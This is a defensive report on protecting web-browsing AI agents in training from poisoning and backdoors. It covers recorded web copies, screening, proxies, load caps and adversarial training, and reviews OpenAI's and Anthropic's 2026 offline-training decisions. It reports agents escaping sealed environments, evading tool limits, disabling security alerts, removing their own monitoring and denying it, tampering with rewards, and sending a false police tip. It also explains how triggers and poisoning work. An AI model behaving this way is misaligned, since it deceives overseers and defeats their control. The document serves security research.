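Carlini and colleagues suggest two changes to the capture itself. One is to visit pages in random order over a long period. They put the average time that English Wikipedia takes to undo vandalism at 2.5 hours, so with a random order spread over 24 hours,

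1 − 2.5 ÷ 24 ≈ 90%

of articles would be safe from an edit made at a random time, as long as the attacker doesn't keep putting it back. The other is to capture a page, wait, and then apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing the copy. Volunteers undo about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so waiting a day instead of five minutes would leave a fifth as many. Neither change helps much on a neglected page, or when the edit looks correct to a human reader.

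The recall company could adopt both by recording the pages over a week in random order and holding each new page for another week before adding it. A two-week delay matters little for practising searches.

### Checks that are possible only with a copy

**Hashing.** After the capture, the developer computes a hash for every file and stores the list where the training machines can't change it. Whenever a machine loads the copy, a program recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list. *Trainwreck* (2023), a paper about secretly altering the training data of image classifiers, recommends keeping a clean master copy and using SHA-256 or SHA-512. With an older algorithm such as MD5, an attacker may be able to pad an altered file until its hash matches the original's.

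Checking hashes rejects too much on the live web. Carlini and colleagues compared an image collection from 2018 with what the same addresses served in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million still had the original hash. Many websites had just resized or recompressed their pictures. Files in a private copy have no such reason to change, so any mismatch deserves investigation. A matching hash shows that a page hasn't changed since the day of capture, but not whether it was hostile that day.

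To find short-lived edits, the developer can record each page three times, several days apart, and compare the text. A program keeps sentences that appear in at least two captures and sends the others to a reviewer. A one-hour edit will appear in at most one capture unless the editor restores it in time for another. The program will also send genuine news to the reviewer at first, so the reviewer should see the date and source of each new sentence.

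Recording the same page from several network locations at about the same time can reveal cloaking. Ordinary pages also vary between recordings, so the program that compares them should look first for added instructions, links and requests for personal details.

An attacker who shows everyone the same text for months passes both comparisons. Many of the injections Khodayari and colleagues found had been online that long. So the developer also needs to search the copy for hidden text and known injection phrases, and to read a sample of the pages the agent will see most often.

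**Removing a page and repeating the run.** Suppose a reviewer discovers, three weeks into training, that a forum page in the copy asks visitors for their postcode to "check eligibility" for a refund. The reviewer uses the log to find which attempts loaded the page and when. The company deletes the page from the copy and the search index, goes back to a version of the model saved before the first load, and trains again. It then gives the original and retrained models the same test tasks and compares how often they send a postcode to a site that doesn't need it.

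This comparison would be weak on the live web, because thousands of other pages would have changed between the two runs. With a copy, the forum page is the only planned difference. The models can still differ by chance, so a small gap is weak evidence unless it appears again in further runs. Repeating part of a long run takes a lot of compute. A quicker first step is to check what the agent did after loading the page in each attempt. If it never sent a postcode or did anything else unusual, the page probably had little effect.

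### Stale pages, answer keys and refreshes

A copy can mislead without anyone attacking it, often because related pages were saved on different dates. If the recorder saved a regulator's list in March and the manufacturer's notice in May, the list may be missing a recall that the notice describes. Attempts at the same task will then split between two answers, depending on which page each attempt opened. Recording related pages on the same day prevents this.

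The whole copy can also become outdated. The developer would then see the agent's scores hold steady on the copy but drop in tests on live sites. It would fail on page layouts or menus added since the recording.

OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces*, a help page about a product that searches stored pages, says that pages may refresh on different schedules and that results may not include the time of capture. It advises customers not to rely on the feature to prove what a page said at a particular time. Grading requires that information, so a training copy needs a capture date for every page.

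Copied answer keys are easier to find in a recording than on the live web. Before training, a program can search every stored page for runs of eight or more words from each question and flag the matches. This search will miss reworded questions. During training, a sign of a missed key is a sudden rise in the agent's success on questions from one public source, along with shorter attempts that open the same page just before answering. The developer can delete that page and search for others like it, including copies at different addresses.

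Each refresh brings the original risks back. A new capture may restore an answer key that the developer deleted, or record a lapsed domain under its new owner. If the refresh happens on the first of every month, an outsider can time an edit to it, so the developer should choose a random date each time and keep it private. The order of the pages should change too, because a site owner could still work out a regular pattern from the recorder's visits in the server's log. One sign of a timed edit is text that appears in the scheduled capture but not in captures made a day earlier and a day later.

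When making the new capture, the developer can keep the old files and hashes for pages that haven't changed and check only the new and altered ones. If 3% of a million pages have changed, a program can compare all 30,000 in full and people can review the ones it flags. The developer should also keep the previous copy, because any later investigation of a model has to use the pages that the model read.

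## Judging a sealed setup: OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026

Checking a recorded copy protects a model only if the agent can't read anything else. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic said it had ended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. On 23 October, OpenAI said it was training its frontier (most capable) models without live access. Outsiders have to judge these claims mostly from what the companies publish.

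Only OpenAI's decision directly closes the route by which a live page could poison a model, because it covers training, which changes the model's weights. Anthropic's decision covers evaluations, which only measure a model. The two are easy to confuse, and the French technology site Clubic described OpenAI as doing what Anthropic had decided two weeks earlier.

### What each company cut off

According to Search Engine Journal, Anthropic previously blocked live access only in some high-risk and cybersecurity evaluations. It has since dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline. It announced no change to web access in its customers' products.

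How Anthropic trains its models is less clear. Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) mentions that the company set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. A default can have exceptions, so an assessor would still need to ask whether any training task has one.

ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents, OpenAI Is Now Training Its* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's statement on X in full. The company said it had removed live access "for all frontier models during training" and built an "offline world", a cached version of the web where models can still learn to browse, search and use applications.

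| | Anthropic, 9 October | OpenAI, 23 October |
|---|---|---|
| What the decision covers | All internal evaluations | Training of frontier models |
| What it leaves open | How Anthropic trains | Training of other models, and some evaluations |
| Reason | Claude's unintended actions on other organizations' websites | The harm a misaligned agent could do to outside systems |
| When live access may return | When Anthropic has confirmed that its security and monitoring reliably catch such actions | When better safeguards "justify broader internet access" |

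ETV Bharat says OpenAI's policy started on 1 October, but OpenAI also said that a model had found a way out of the offline world on 20 September, so the offline world must be older than that. OpenAI strengthened it, then resumed training on 1 October. A model released in late 2026 may therefore have gone through some of its training before the change. Later clean training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor, so an assessor needs the dates of each stage of the model's training as well as the date of the policy.

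### Protecting websites from agents

Both companies justified their decisions by citing what agents had done, or might do, to other people's systems. Anthropic had found that its models had submitted forms they shouldn't have, exploited a flaw in a university's server and accessed public data that normally costs money. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. IANS reports that Anthropic's disclosures led the White House to direct AI companies to secure their systems.

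In one of Anthropic's cases, an unreleased research model submitted a real government form because its practice copy had failed to load or the model had accidentally closed it. The model could evidently reach the real site as well as the copy. If the same thing happened in training, any fault in the copy could send the model to a page that an outsider can edit.

In another case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a homicide. According to the police, Anthropic did not discover this until 28 September, 72 days later. Unlike the tip, a hostile page that an agent only reads leaves no record in somebody else's system, so the developer has to find it in its own logs.

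OpenAI based its decision on the state of alignment research, monitoring systems and "the security of internet infrastructure", as quoted by Engadget. Neither the statement on X nor the accounts of OpenAI's post in Engadget and IANS mention outsiders poisoning a model. The closest mention in the coverage of Anthropic's report is in Search Engine Journal, which says the company limits some of its page-fetching tools to block unwanted actions such as injection attacks. Several models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5, had got around those limits. A developer therefore can't rely on a filter against hostile pages if the agent has a reason to avoid it.

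The companies' reasons also affect what happens when live access returns, because better control of agents does not by itself make live training safe from poisoning. If OpenAI develops a monitor that stops its agents from ever attacking a website, that might satisfy its condition for restoring access. But the monitor could still let an agent enter an email address to see a kettle's capacity, so the policy could still learn to give away personal details.

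### The leak on 20 September

On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run that should have been offline got answers from a chatbot on the public internet. (IANS dates the incident to 2 September, but OpenAI's statement gives the 20th.) According to Clubic, OpenAI's staff received a top-priority alert less than 12 minutes after the chatbot's first reply, and a reviewer acknowledged it three minutes later. But the agent continued for almost two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

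In August, OpenAI had described a stricter procedure, under which staff were to pause the activity after such an alert unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The September run continued for about five times that long.

The replies an agent receives matter more for poisoning than the questions it sends. Whenever an agent can ask an outside service a question and read the answer, the service's operator can write to the agent. OpenAI could have screened a stored page beforehand, but not these replies. None of the reports suggests that the chatbot's operator tried to influence the model, but a hostile operator could have used the same connection to do so.

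Exposure through a leak can also grow during training, even if it starts close to zero. Suppose one of eight attempts queries an outside chatbot and answers correctly, while the other seven stay inside the copy and fail. The successful attempt has an advantage of +2.65, so even with loss masking, the update makes the policy more likely to query the chatbot again and rely on its reply.

All of that exposure may go to one outsider. If 1 in 1,000 attempts in a run of 160,000 consults the same chatbot once, the chatbot's operator can write 160 replies. A site with a 0.01% share of the live run's 1.6 million page loads would get the same number of loads.

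An alert can stop further replies but not the first, which the agent has already read. The developer can still keep that attempt out of the next update. It is unclear from Clubic's account whether OpenAI did so, but the company decided not to resume training that model. This is the safest response if nobody is sure which updates the leak affected.

### Testing whether the seal holds

Before restarting, OpenAI had its most capable hacking agents look for weaknesses in its research environments. Clubic reports that the agents had the infrastructure's source code and used hundreds of billions of tokens. They found previously unknown software flaws and ways to escape from virtual machines, which are meant to separate an agent from the computer it runs on. OpenAI says it has reported and fixed many of the virtual-machine weaknesses. It has reserved computing power to continue such tests and made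 them part of its safety cases, the arguments it uses to decide whether a training run can go ahead.

According to OpenAI's statement, reproduced by ETV Bharat, the agents found no way onto the internet that was both easy to use and hidden from the company's monitors. This test is better evidence than a description of the network would be, but it doesn't rule out routes that are difficult to use or that set off an alert. In September the alert came only after the agent had received a reply, so a route that OpenAI can detect may still let in some hostile text.

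In the tests, two agents on the same server also exchanged a secret key, even though they had no network or shared files. In principle, an agent that had read a hostile page could use such a channel to pass instructions to others. OpenAI says that most of the hidden channels its agents found are slow and hard to use, and it has added checks for them. An outsider would also have to get an agent to use one, so these channels are a much smaller poisoning risk than an unchecked page in the copy.

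An assessor should also check that agents in training can't edit the program that logs which pages they read, because every later investigation of a hostile page depends on that log. In early October, according to Clubic, an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol turned off alerts to OpenAI's security team, and one running GPT-6 Astra removed its own monitoring module and then denied doing so. OpenAI said both had interpreted ordinary programming instructions as permission. Both incidents happened during internal coding tasks, not training runs.

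### Training tasks that reward the wrong habit

Anthropic's October report has a finding about training as well as evaluation. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, the company is fixing or removing training environments that reward models for working around restrictions on their tools.

This can happen without an attacker. Suppose a task asks for the date of a recall, but the agent's browser tool blocks the only page that gives it. In six of eight attempts, the agent reports that the page is unavailable and scores 0. In the other two, it gets around the block, finds the date and scores 1, so each of those attempts has an advantage of +1.73. The update makes the policy more likely to get around blocks.

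The effect on the weights is the same as when obeying a hostile page helps the agent earn reward, but here the developer's own task unintentionally linked the bad habit to the reward. Deleting a website therefore wouldn't help. The developer could instead make the date available inside the environment or give credit for correctly reporting that the page is blocked. Nobody would be trying to break the task again, whereas an outsider might respond to a repair by writing a new hostile page.

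Accidental faults like this are common. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production training environments for about a month and reviewed the environments. It flagged more than 10% of them for problems including broken tasks, wrong settings and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed injections on about eight in every million web pages. These figures measure different things, and the injection count misses many kinds of hostile page. Even so, a developer who notices strange new behavior in a model should check its own tasks first.

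Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automated monitors as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use for longer. It is now tightening the rules for dismissing a warning. A developer that uses monitors and human reviewers to screen stored pages for hostile text should expect the same problem, especially if most warnings come from harmless articles about prompt injection.

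A developer that discovers a hostile page late in a run could respond as Anthropic did when Claude Mythos Preview learned a bad habit. In February, Anthropic noticed that the model was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The habit had spread from environments whose instructions did mention one. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a version saved before the habit appeared, and changed the environments.

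To see what such faults could lead to, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In simulated tests, the model tried to break out of its sandbox, attacked simulated systems belonging to Anthropic and to others, and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved as much. The experiment suggests that an outsider who created a faulty reward could affect the model's behavior well beyond that task. It doesn't show how many faulty tasks that would take, because all 80 environments were faulty. Another limitation is that a different language model simulated the results of every tool call.

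These accidental faults can make poisoning easier. A policy that has learned to get around restrictions is more likely to try to leave a recorded copy, and once outside, it can read pages that nobody has checked.

### What sealing costs

OpenAI wrote in August that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring alone takes computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use to generate their output. Using a recorded copy doesn't remove the need for monitoring, since the developer still has to watch for leaks.

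In comments to Fortune, relayed in UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler said that cutting data centres off from the internet would practically require research teams to work inside them. He was not convinced that the security benefit would justify this burden for a company acting alone.

Neither company appears to have replied to Adler directly, but OpenAI has chosen a less drastic arrangement. According to Clubic, its researchers still control experiments remotely, while the models can access only the offline world. This can be enough to prevent poisoning from live pages, because researchers can control a run remotely without exposing the model to outside text. Adler's point about acting alone still applies, since competitors that skip the precautions can train faster. Anthropic argued in August for a verifiable way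 to coordinate the pace of development across the industry, but did not propose sealed training as part of it.

A security engineer at OpenAI, who posts anonymously, described a problem more relevant to poisoning. According to UNN, he said that training runs need access to many resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers constantly create, change and test environments. Any of those changes could bring in a package, a document or a set of tasks from the live web. A company with 1,000 researchers each importing one item a week would have to check about 50,000 items a year, even if no agent ever reached the internet. OpenAI now says it can always prevent unauthorized access to the real internet, but that claim doesn't cover material authorized staff bring in.

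TechCrunch, as relayed by UNN, adds that nobody yet knows how well models trained in the offline world will perform compared with models trained on the open internet. OpenAI has not published such a comparison, so outsiders can't tell how much capability, if any, it gives up for the added security.

### What an assessor should ask

The word "offline" may apply to only one of an agent's tools. According to the help text for ChatGPT's offline web search, as reproduced by Search Engine Roundtable, turning on this feature without a broader security mode leaves most other ChatGPT features unchanged. An assessor should therefore ask about every tool the agent can use, then about where the stored content came from and what happens when something goes wrong. The table lists the answers available for OpenAI's frontier training in late October 2026.

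| Question | Public information about OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Which models and stages of training does "offline" cover? | All training of frontier models, but no dates for individual models |
| Which tools does the seal cover? | Browsers, computer-use tools and coding environments |
| Can agents communicate with one another? | Only with authorization, though tests found hidden channels |
| What does the agent receive when a page is missing? | No answer in the statement or press reports |
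| Who could edit the pages before capture, and when did the capture happen? | Only that the copy consists of indexed and cached web content |
| Who checked the copy for hostile text and answer keys, and how? | No account of such checks in the statement or press reports |
| How do staff check new packages, documents and tasks? | No answer in the statement or press reports |
| Who has tried to break the seal? | OpenAI's own agents, with access to the source code |
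| How quickly do staff stop a leak? | About two and a half hours after the alert in September |
| What happens to a model after a leak? | OpenAI abandoned the September model, but has announced no general rule |
| What would bring live access back? | Better safeguards, with no stated measure and no mention of poisoning |

Public information is therefore fairly good on how OpenAI keeps agents from getting out, but poor on what it lets into the copy, which is where an assessor interested in poisoning should spend most of their time. Most of these questions remain open for Anthropic, because its October decision did not concern training.

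A company's own assurance isn't enough to show that a system is sealed. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, the instructions said Claude had no internet access, but a setting in an outside company's test environment had left the connection open. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify the settings before every evaluation and to have the model try to escape under close supervision.

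An assessor can add two tests for incoming content. In one, the assessor publishes a harmless page that defines an invented word after the capture date, then asks agents inside the sealed environment to find out what the word means. If any agent gives the right meaning, live content is getting in. A failure to find it is reassuring only if capable agents have made many serious attempts.

The other test checks how the developer screens pages. Before the next capture, the assessor adds hidden but harmless instructions, such as a request to end every answer with a certain phrase, to some of their own web pages. The developer's capture team should know that there will be a test, but not which pages it uses. If 20 of these pages enter the collection and the screening removes 12, the assessor can learn from the other 8 which kinds of hidden text it misses. The developer can then remove those pages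 before any agent trains on them.

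## Limiting the damage when live access is kept

Some developers will train on live pages anyway, because they can't build a copy or because the task, such as following an online auction, needs pages that change from minute to minute. They can limit an outsider's influence before the agent sends a request, when the site replies, before each update to the model, and over the whole training run.

### Approved sites and read-only access

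The developer can send all the agent's traffic through a proxy, a server that passes on requests to approved sites and refuses the rest. The proxy has to run on a machine the agent can't change, because several Claude models got around the limits on their page-fetching tools. It should also check redirects and scripts from other companies, since both can bring in text from unapproved sites.

A short list of sites gives each site a larger share of the page loads. If the 1.6 million loads in the earlier estimate go to only 500 sites, each site gets 3,200 on average, or 0.2% of the total, which is 20 times the 160 loads of a site with a 0.01% share. The developer should therefore choose sites by who can edit them, and prefer a regulator's site to a popular forum.

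With read-only access, the proxy lets the agent fetch pages but not submit forms. This protects the sites more than the policy, because a hostile page can affect the agent just by being read. However, it can prevent the agent from earning more reward by obeying the page. The kettle seller who hides the capacities until visitors enter an email address gains nothing if the proxy blocks the form, because attempts that obey the page then have to guess, just like those that don't.

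The seller could get around a simple filter by having the agent put the email address in the URL of the next page, because the request would then look ordinary. To prevent this, the proxy can refuse any request that contains the invented customer's details, and open only links that have already appeared on a page or in search results. The agent then can't use a site's own search box, which rules out some tasks.

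### Storing every response

The proxy should save each reply exactly as it arrived, with the time, the full address and the attempt that received it. The training program adds the attempt's score, its advantage and which update used the attempt. If pages with images average 2 megabytes, 1.6 million replies take up 3.2 terabytes, which fits on one large disk.

When someone finds a hostile page, the developer can look up every update it influenced. To repeat an update, the program loads the model as it was just before that update, leaves out the attempts that read the page, recalculates the advantages of the remaining attempts and applies the result.

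This correction is exact for only one update. In the next round of attempts, the corrected policy would have acted slightly differently and requested pages that nobody saved. The developer can reuse the old attempts, although a slightly different policy produced them, or send the corrected policy back to a web that has since changed. Both options get worse with each later update, so it helps to find hostile pages early.

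### Holding attempts for review

The developer can keep an attempt out of the training update until someone has reviewed the pages it read. Reviewing every page would take too long, so the proxy compares each reply with the last stored version of the page and holds attempts that read a new or recently changed page.

Even this rule can stop most of the training. Suppose that 5% of page loads involve such a page and that these loads are scattered at random. Then

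1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

of attempts with ten loads include at least one. A group of eight attempts has 80 loads, so about 98% of groups would have at least one attempt on hold. If only 0.1% of loads meet the rule, the share of groups falls to about 8%, or roughly 1,500 of the 20,000 tasks. The rule should therefore ignore new prices and dates, and look for new instructions, forms, links to other sites and requests for personal details. People have to read the pages that it holds, given how badly the guardrail models in *Malice in Agentland* did.

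Attempts also become outdated while they wait for review, and GRPO works best with attempts by the current policy. It is simpler to leave a held attempt out, calculate the advantages from the rest of the group, and rerun the task after the review. Hostile text that an outsider published long before the run will pass this check, since the page is neither new nor changed.

### Capping loads by owner

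A cap on the number of times agents can load each site limits the harm from pages that pass the other checks. If a site would otherwise get 160 loads, a cap of 40 cuts that by three quarters. But an outsider with four such sites can get 40 loads on each, which brings the total back to 160.

| Sites the outsider runs | No cap | 40 loads per site | 40 loads per owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 40 | 40 |
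| 4 | 640 | 160 | 40 |
| 10 | 1,600 | 400 | 40 |

A cap per site therefore raises the outsider's costs only slightly, since a domain usually costs a small yearly fee, though getting the agent to visit each site takes more work. A cap per owner is much stronger, but the developer has to find out which sites have the same owner. Shared registration details, servers, visitor-tracking codes and page templates all help, though a careful outsider can avoid them. It is safer to put all sites without an identifiable owner under one joint limit. If that limit is 400 loads, an outsider with 100 anonymous sites can't get more than 400 in total, but honest small sites without an identifiable owner have to share the same 400.

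On a platform such as Reddit, where both the company and its users can write content, the developer needs a limit on how much the agent reads from the company and a much lower one for each thread. The count should include search snippets, repeated passes through the tasks and any earlier trace collection. Once an owner reaches the limit, the proxy should remove their pages from the search results, so that the agent doesn't fail by following a sensible link to a blocked page.

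Nobody knows whether a cap of 40 page loads per site is safe. In the imitation experiments on τ-Bench, 40 poisoned examples had no effect and 100 produced leaks in almost every test. If the agent obeys a page half of the time and the developer keeps half of those attempts, 40 loads give 10 poisoned examples. An outsider would then need ten sites to reach 100.

### Checking only part of the data

Reviewers can't check every score, so they need to know how many checks are enough. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, answered this for a bandit, a very simple learner that repeatedly chooses from a fixed list of actions to find the one with the highest average reward. In their model, the attacker sees each choice and can change the reward the learner receives.

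An attacker can easily steer the learner by changing the reward to 0 whenever it chooses any action other than the one the attacker wants. The learner soon learns to avoid the other actions, so the attacker rarely has to interfere again. The number of changes grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from a thousand rounds to a million roughly doubles it.

The defence needs similarly few checks. The learner verifies every reward during a trial period, picks the best action, and then ignores all later rewards. The expected number of checks is proportional to

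log(rounds) ÷ gap²

added up over the inferior actions, where the gap is how much less an action earns on average than the best one. A gap of 0.1 requires 25 times as many checks as a gap of 0.5. When two actions earn the same, no number of checks can separate them. A shopping agent that leaks a postcode and still buys the right kettle is in this position, unless the check also counts the leak.

This defence works against any attacker, but only if the learner can make as many checks as it needs. If the number of checks is fixed in advance and the attacker can change any number of rewards, the learner cannot fully recover unless the number of checks grows in proportion to the number of rounds. With fewer checks, the guaranteed minimum loss is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of checks, so halving that loss takes four times as many checks.

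Rangi and colleagues assume that a check always reveals the true reward and that the attacker changes only the reward. A website owner usually leaves the reward alone and changes what the agent sees. Rangi and colleagues also leave reinforcement learning with many steps for future work. A later paper by the same four researchers, *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022), studies attacks in that setting. It finds that an attacker who can change both rewards and actions can impose any policy without knowing how the environment works. The total tampering needed grows with the square root of the length of training, so a run four times as long needs only twice as much tampering.

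*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence for language models. It studies models that cheat on programming tasks, for example by supplying their own test function, which a basic grader runs. A stricter grader catches the cheating, but the researchers let it check only a third of the attempts that the basic grader accepted. At the start, the models cheated in about a quarter of all attempts.

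| Which accepted attempts the strict grader checked | Cheating at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| A third, in randomly chosen groups | 36–52% |
| A third, starting with the groups that had the fewest successes | Near zero |

The order matters because a single success in eight attempts has an advantage of +2.65, while each success has an advantage of only +0.38 when seven of the eight succeed. An undetected cheat therefore moves the policy much further when it is the only success in its group.

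The penalty for a detected cheat matters as much as the order in which groups are checked. Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and the only success in a group of eight is a cheat. If the developer changes the cheat's score to 0, all eight scores are equal and the policy learns nothing from the group. Changing it to −1 instead gives the cheat an advantage of −2.65, which makes cheating less likely. When Li and colleagues gave detected cheats the score of an ordinary failure, checking the groups with the fewest successes worked no better than checking random ones.

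A developer could check attempts for poisoning in the same order, starting with rare successes that relied on an unfamiliar site. This order is wrong for trace collection, because a group in which all eight attempts obey a hostile page and succeed would be reviewed last, even though it supplies eight poisoned examples. The experiments also had a reliable strict grader and far more cheating than one outsider is likely to cause. Even under those conditions, checking a tenth of the accepted attempts was not enough, and cheating stayed at 40–45%. The models had only 3 and 4 billion parameters.

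### Training on hostile pages deliberately

Besides blocking hostile pages, a developer can write some and penalize the policy for obeying them. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a method of this kind called ARLAS. One language model, the attacker, reads the task and the current page and writes an injection, which the program inserts at a random line. A second model, the agent, has an invented user's private details and tries to complete the task without revealing them.

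| Outcome of an attempt | Agent's reward | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed, nothing leaked | +1 | −1 |
| Task failed, nothing leaked | −1 | −1 |
| Private details leaked | −1 | +1 |

A leak ends the attempt at once, so the agent can't make up for it by finishing the task. If four of eight attempts send the customer's postcode to a stranger and the other four safely buy the right kettle, the attempts that leak get an advantage of −1 and the others get +1.

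Failures and leaks both score −1, so the agent can't earn reward by refusing to act. The disadvantage is that if no attempt in a group succeeds safely, they all score the same and the agent learns nothing about leaking from that group. A developer could avoid this by scoring leaks lower than failures.

Both models first imitate 10,000 recorded attempts by larger models, with the unsuccessful ones removed, and then train together with GRPO. The attacker always faces the newest agent, while the agent faces a randomly chosen earlier version of the attacker. If the agent faced only the newest attacker, it might forget how to resist old tricks that the attacker had stopped using.

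*Dual-Modality Multi-Stage Adversarial Safety Training* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes DMAST, a method that uses the same rewards for agents that read both a screenshot and a text version of each page. One model plays both attacker and agent, with different instructions for each. The attacker changes the page's code, so the fake content appears in both versions. In a preliminary test on an untrained model, attacks that appeared only in the text succeeded 24.1% of the time, compared with 34.4% for those only in the screenshot and 35.7% for those in both.

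DMAST also adds a stage between imitation and reinforcement learning. A model that can see both the clean and the attacked page writes reasoning that leads to the correct action without mentioning the attack, and the agent learns to imitate this reasoning. This keeps the agent on its task, but it also teaches the agent not to mention hostile text, so people reviewing the logs can't rely on the agent to point it out.

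| Method, model and test | Attack success before | After | Task success before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARLAS, Gemma 3 12B, AgentDojo | 6.3% | 5.4% | 24.4% | 25.8% |
| ARLAS, Qwen3 14B, AgentDojo | 1.6% | 1.4% | 30.2% | 31.2% |
| DMAST, Gemma 3 12B, MiniWob++ | 18.9% | 10.8% | 14.0% | 25.7% |
| DMAST, Gemma 3 12B, VisualWebArena | 41.2% | 21.4% | 6.2% | 10.2% |

The improvement is small on AgentDojo, a security test with tasks and attacks that ARLAS had not used in training. When Wang and colleagues trained the Gemma agent only to complete tasks, with no attacker, attack success on AgentDojo rose to 8.0%. Ordinary reinforcement learning can evidently leave an agent more vulnerable than before.

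DMAST roughly halved attack success on both MiniWob++, a set of small practice pages, and VisualWebArena, which has more realistic sites. The researchers kept 28 of the MiniWob++ tasks out of training. On VisualWebArena, task success rose from 6.2% to 10.2%, but with about 100 tasks, the rise could be due to chance. A written warning in the agent's instructions, without any training, cut attack success on VisualWebArena to 8.2%, but the agent completed only 3.1% of the tasks. With both the training and the warning, attack success was 7.2% and task success was 8.2%, which suggests that developers should use both.

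### Backdoors with an unknown trigger

Developers can help prevent an agent from learning to leak private details by adding deliberately hostile pages to its training and penalizing leaks on them. If the developer's log also catches leaks on live pages, the penalty counteracts an outsider's attempts to reward them. Both methods detect leaks by searching for the private details in what the agent sends, so an agent might escape the penalty if a page asks it to write a postcode backwards.

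The same training is unlikely to remove an existing backdoor. If the agent misbehaves only when it reads "harbour-grey finish", the penalty has no effect unless the attacker model happens to write that phrase or something close to it. Neither ARLAS nor DMAST set out to test this.

Evidence from other kinds of training suggests that backdoors are hard to remove. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that a range of safety training methods failed to remove them. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) adds that adversarial training can teach a model to hide its trigger better. A more hopeful approach disturbs the model's internal calculations during training instead of the text it reads. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports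 that, in tests, this removed backdoors more effectively without knowledge of the trigger.

### Testing the finished model

Ordinary tests can miss a backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model that still answers about 88% of ordinary questions correctly, but agrees with almost any wrong answer the user suggests when a question begins with "Quartz ledger:".

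A developer who stored every response can do better by building test tasks from the pages the policy read, since these may contain the trigger even if nobody has recognised it. For each site owner whose pages the policy loaded many times, the developer gives the agent new tasks on the saved pages and records whether it sends personal details, opens unrelated sites or buys the wrong item.

The next step is to train a second model without the suspect sites and give both models the same tests. Suppose that in 2,000 tasks on saved pages from those sites, the original leaks a postcode 40 times and the second model 10 times. A gap that large is unlikely to come from chance in the test, but it could come from random differences between training runs. Training a third model, also without those sites, shows how much the results vary. If it leaks a postcode 35 times, the original's 40 leaks no longer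 look suspicious.

The comparison can also miss poison. Both models will have the same backdoor if it came from the base model, from imitated traces, or from another site that the developer failed to exclude and that has the same owner. They will also behave alike if no test task contains the trigger.

Haselhorst and colleagues search for behaviour that nobody thought to test. They train a public model, which they assume is clean, to match the suspect model's activations (the numbers inside a model as it processes text) on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The public model picks up the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour, because ordinary prompts don't trigger it. They then give both models 518 groups of ten prompts and rank the groups by how much the activations differ.

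One of their suspect models quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that were merely about Harry Potter stood out by about six standard deviations, and prompts about obsession with other fictional worlds by almost three, even though neither kind of prompt set off the backdoor. A tester could therefore find the right subject without guessing the trigger. All eight backdoored models in the study showed a clear difference when the trigger was present. A model retrained without the suspect sites might be a closer comparison than a public model, but the researchers did not try this.

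The method is much weaker when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because the string has no related subjects that could reveal it. The researchers also placed a few prompt groups close to the triggers, and their models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters.

Microsoft built a backdoor scanner that needs no second model. It gets the model being tested to repeat fragments of its training data, which often include the poisoned examples, and then checks which fragments change the model's attention and make its output unusually predictable. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. It found a working trigger in most but not all of six models with a backdoor that produces varied insecure code, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. The scanner may be less useful after reinforcement learning on web pages. Loss masking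 keeps the model from learning to reproduce a page, so it may not have memorized the trigger.

Haselhorst and colleagues warn that "a clean result is not a proof of absence". If an agent leaks nothing in 1,000 tests, its true leak rate on similar tasks could still be as high as 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. An agent that carries out 100,000 tasks a day could then leak up to 300 times a day. On tasks that contain an untested trigger, the rate could be 100%. Some triggers are hard to include in any test. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors whose trigger is spread over several parts of a conversation, and others that become active only when someone trains the model further, which a customer might do after the developer's tests.

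A developer can reduce the harm from whatever the tests miss by restricting the released agent. The browser could ask the customer before it sends an address or postcode to any site except the shop taking the order. This would stop a leak to another site whatever triggered it, provided the browser recognises the details and the customer reads the question before agreeing.
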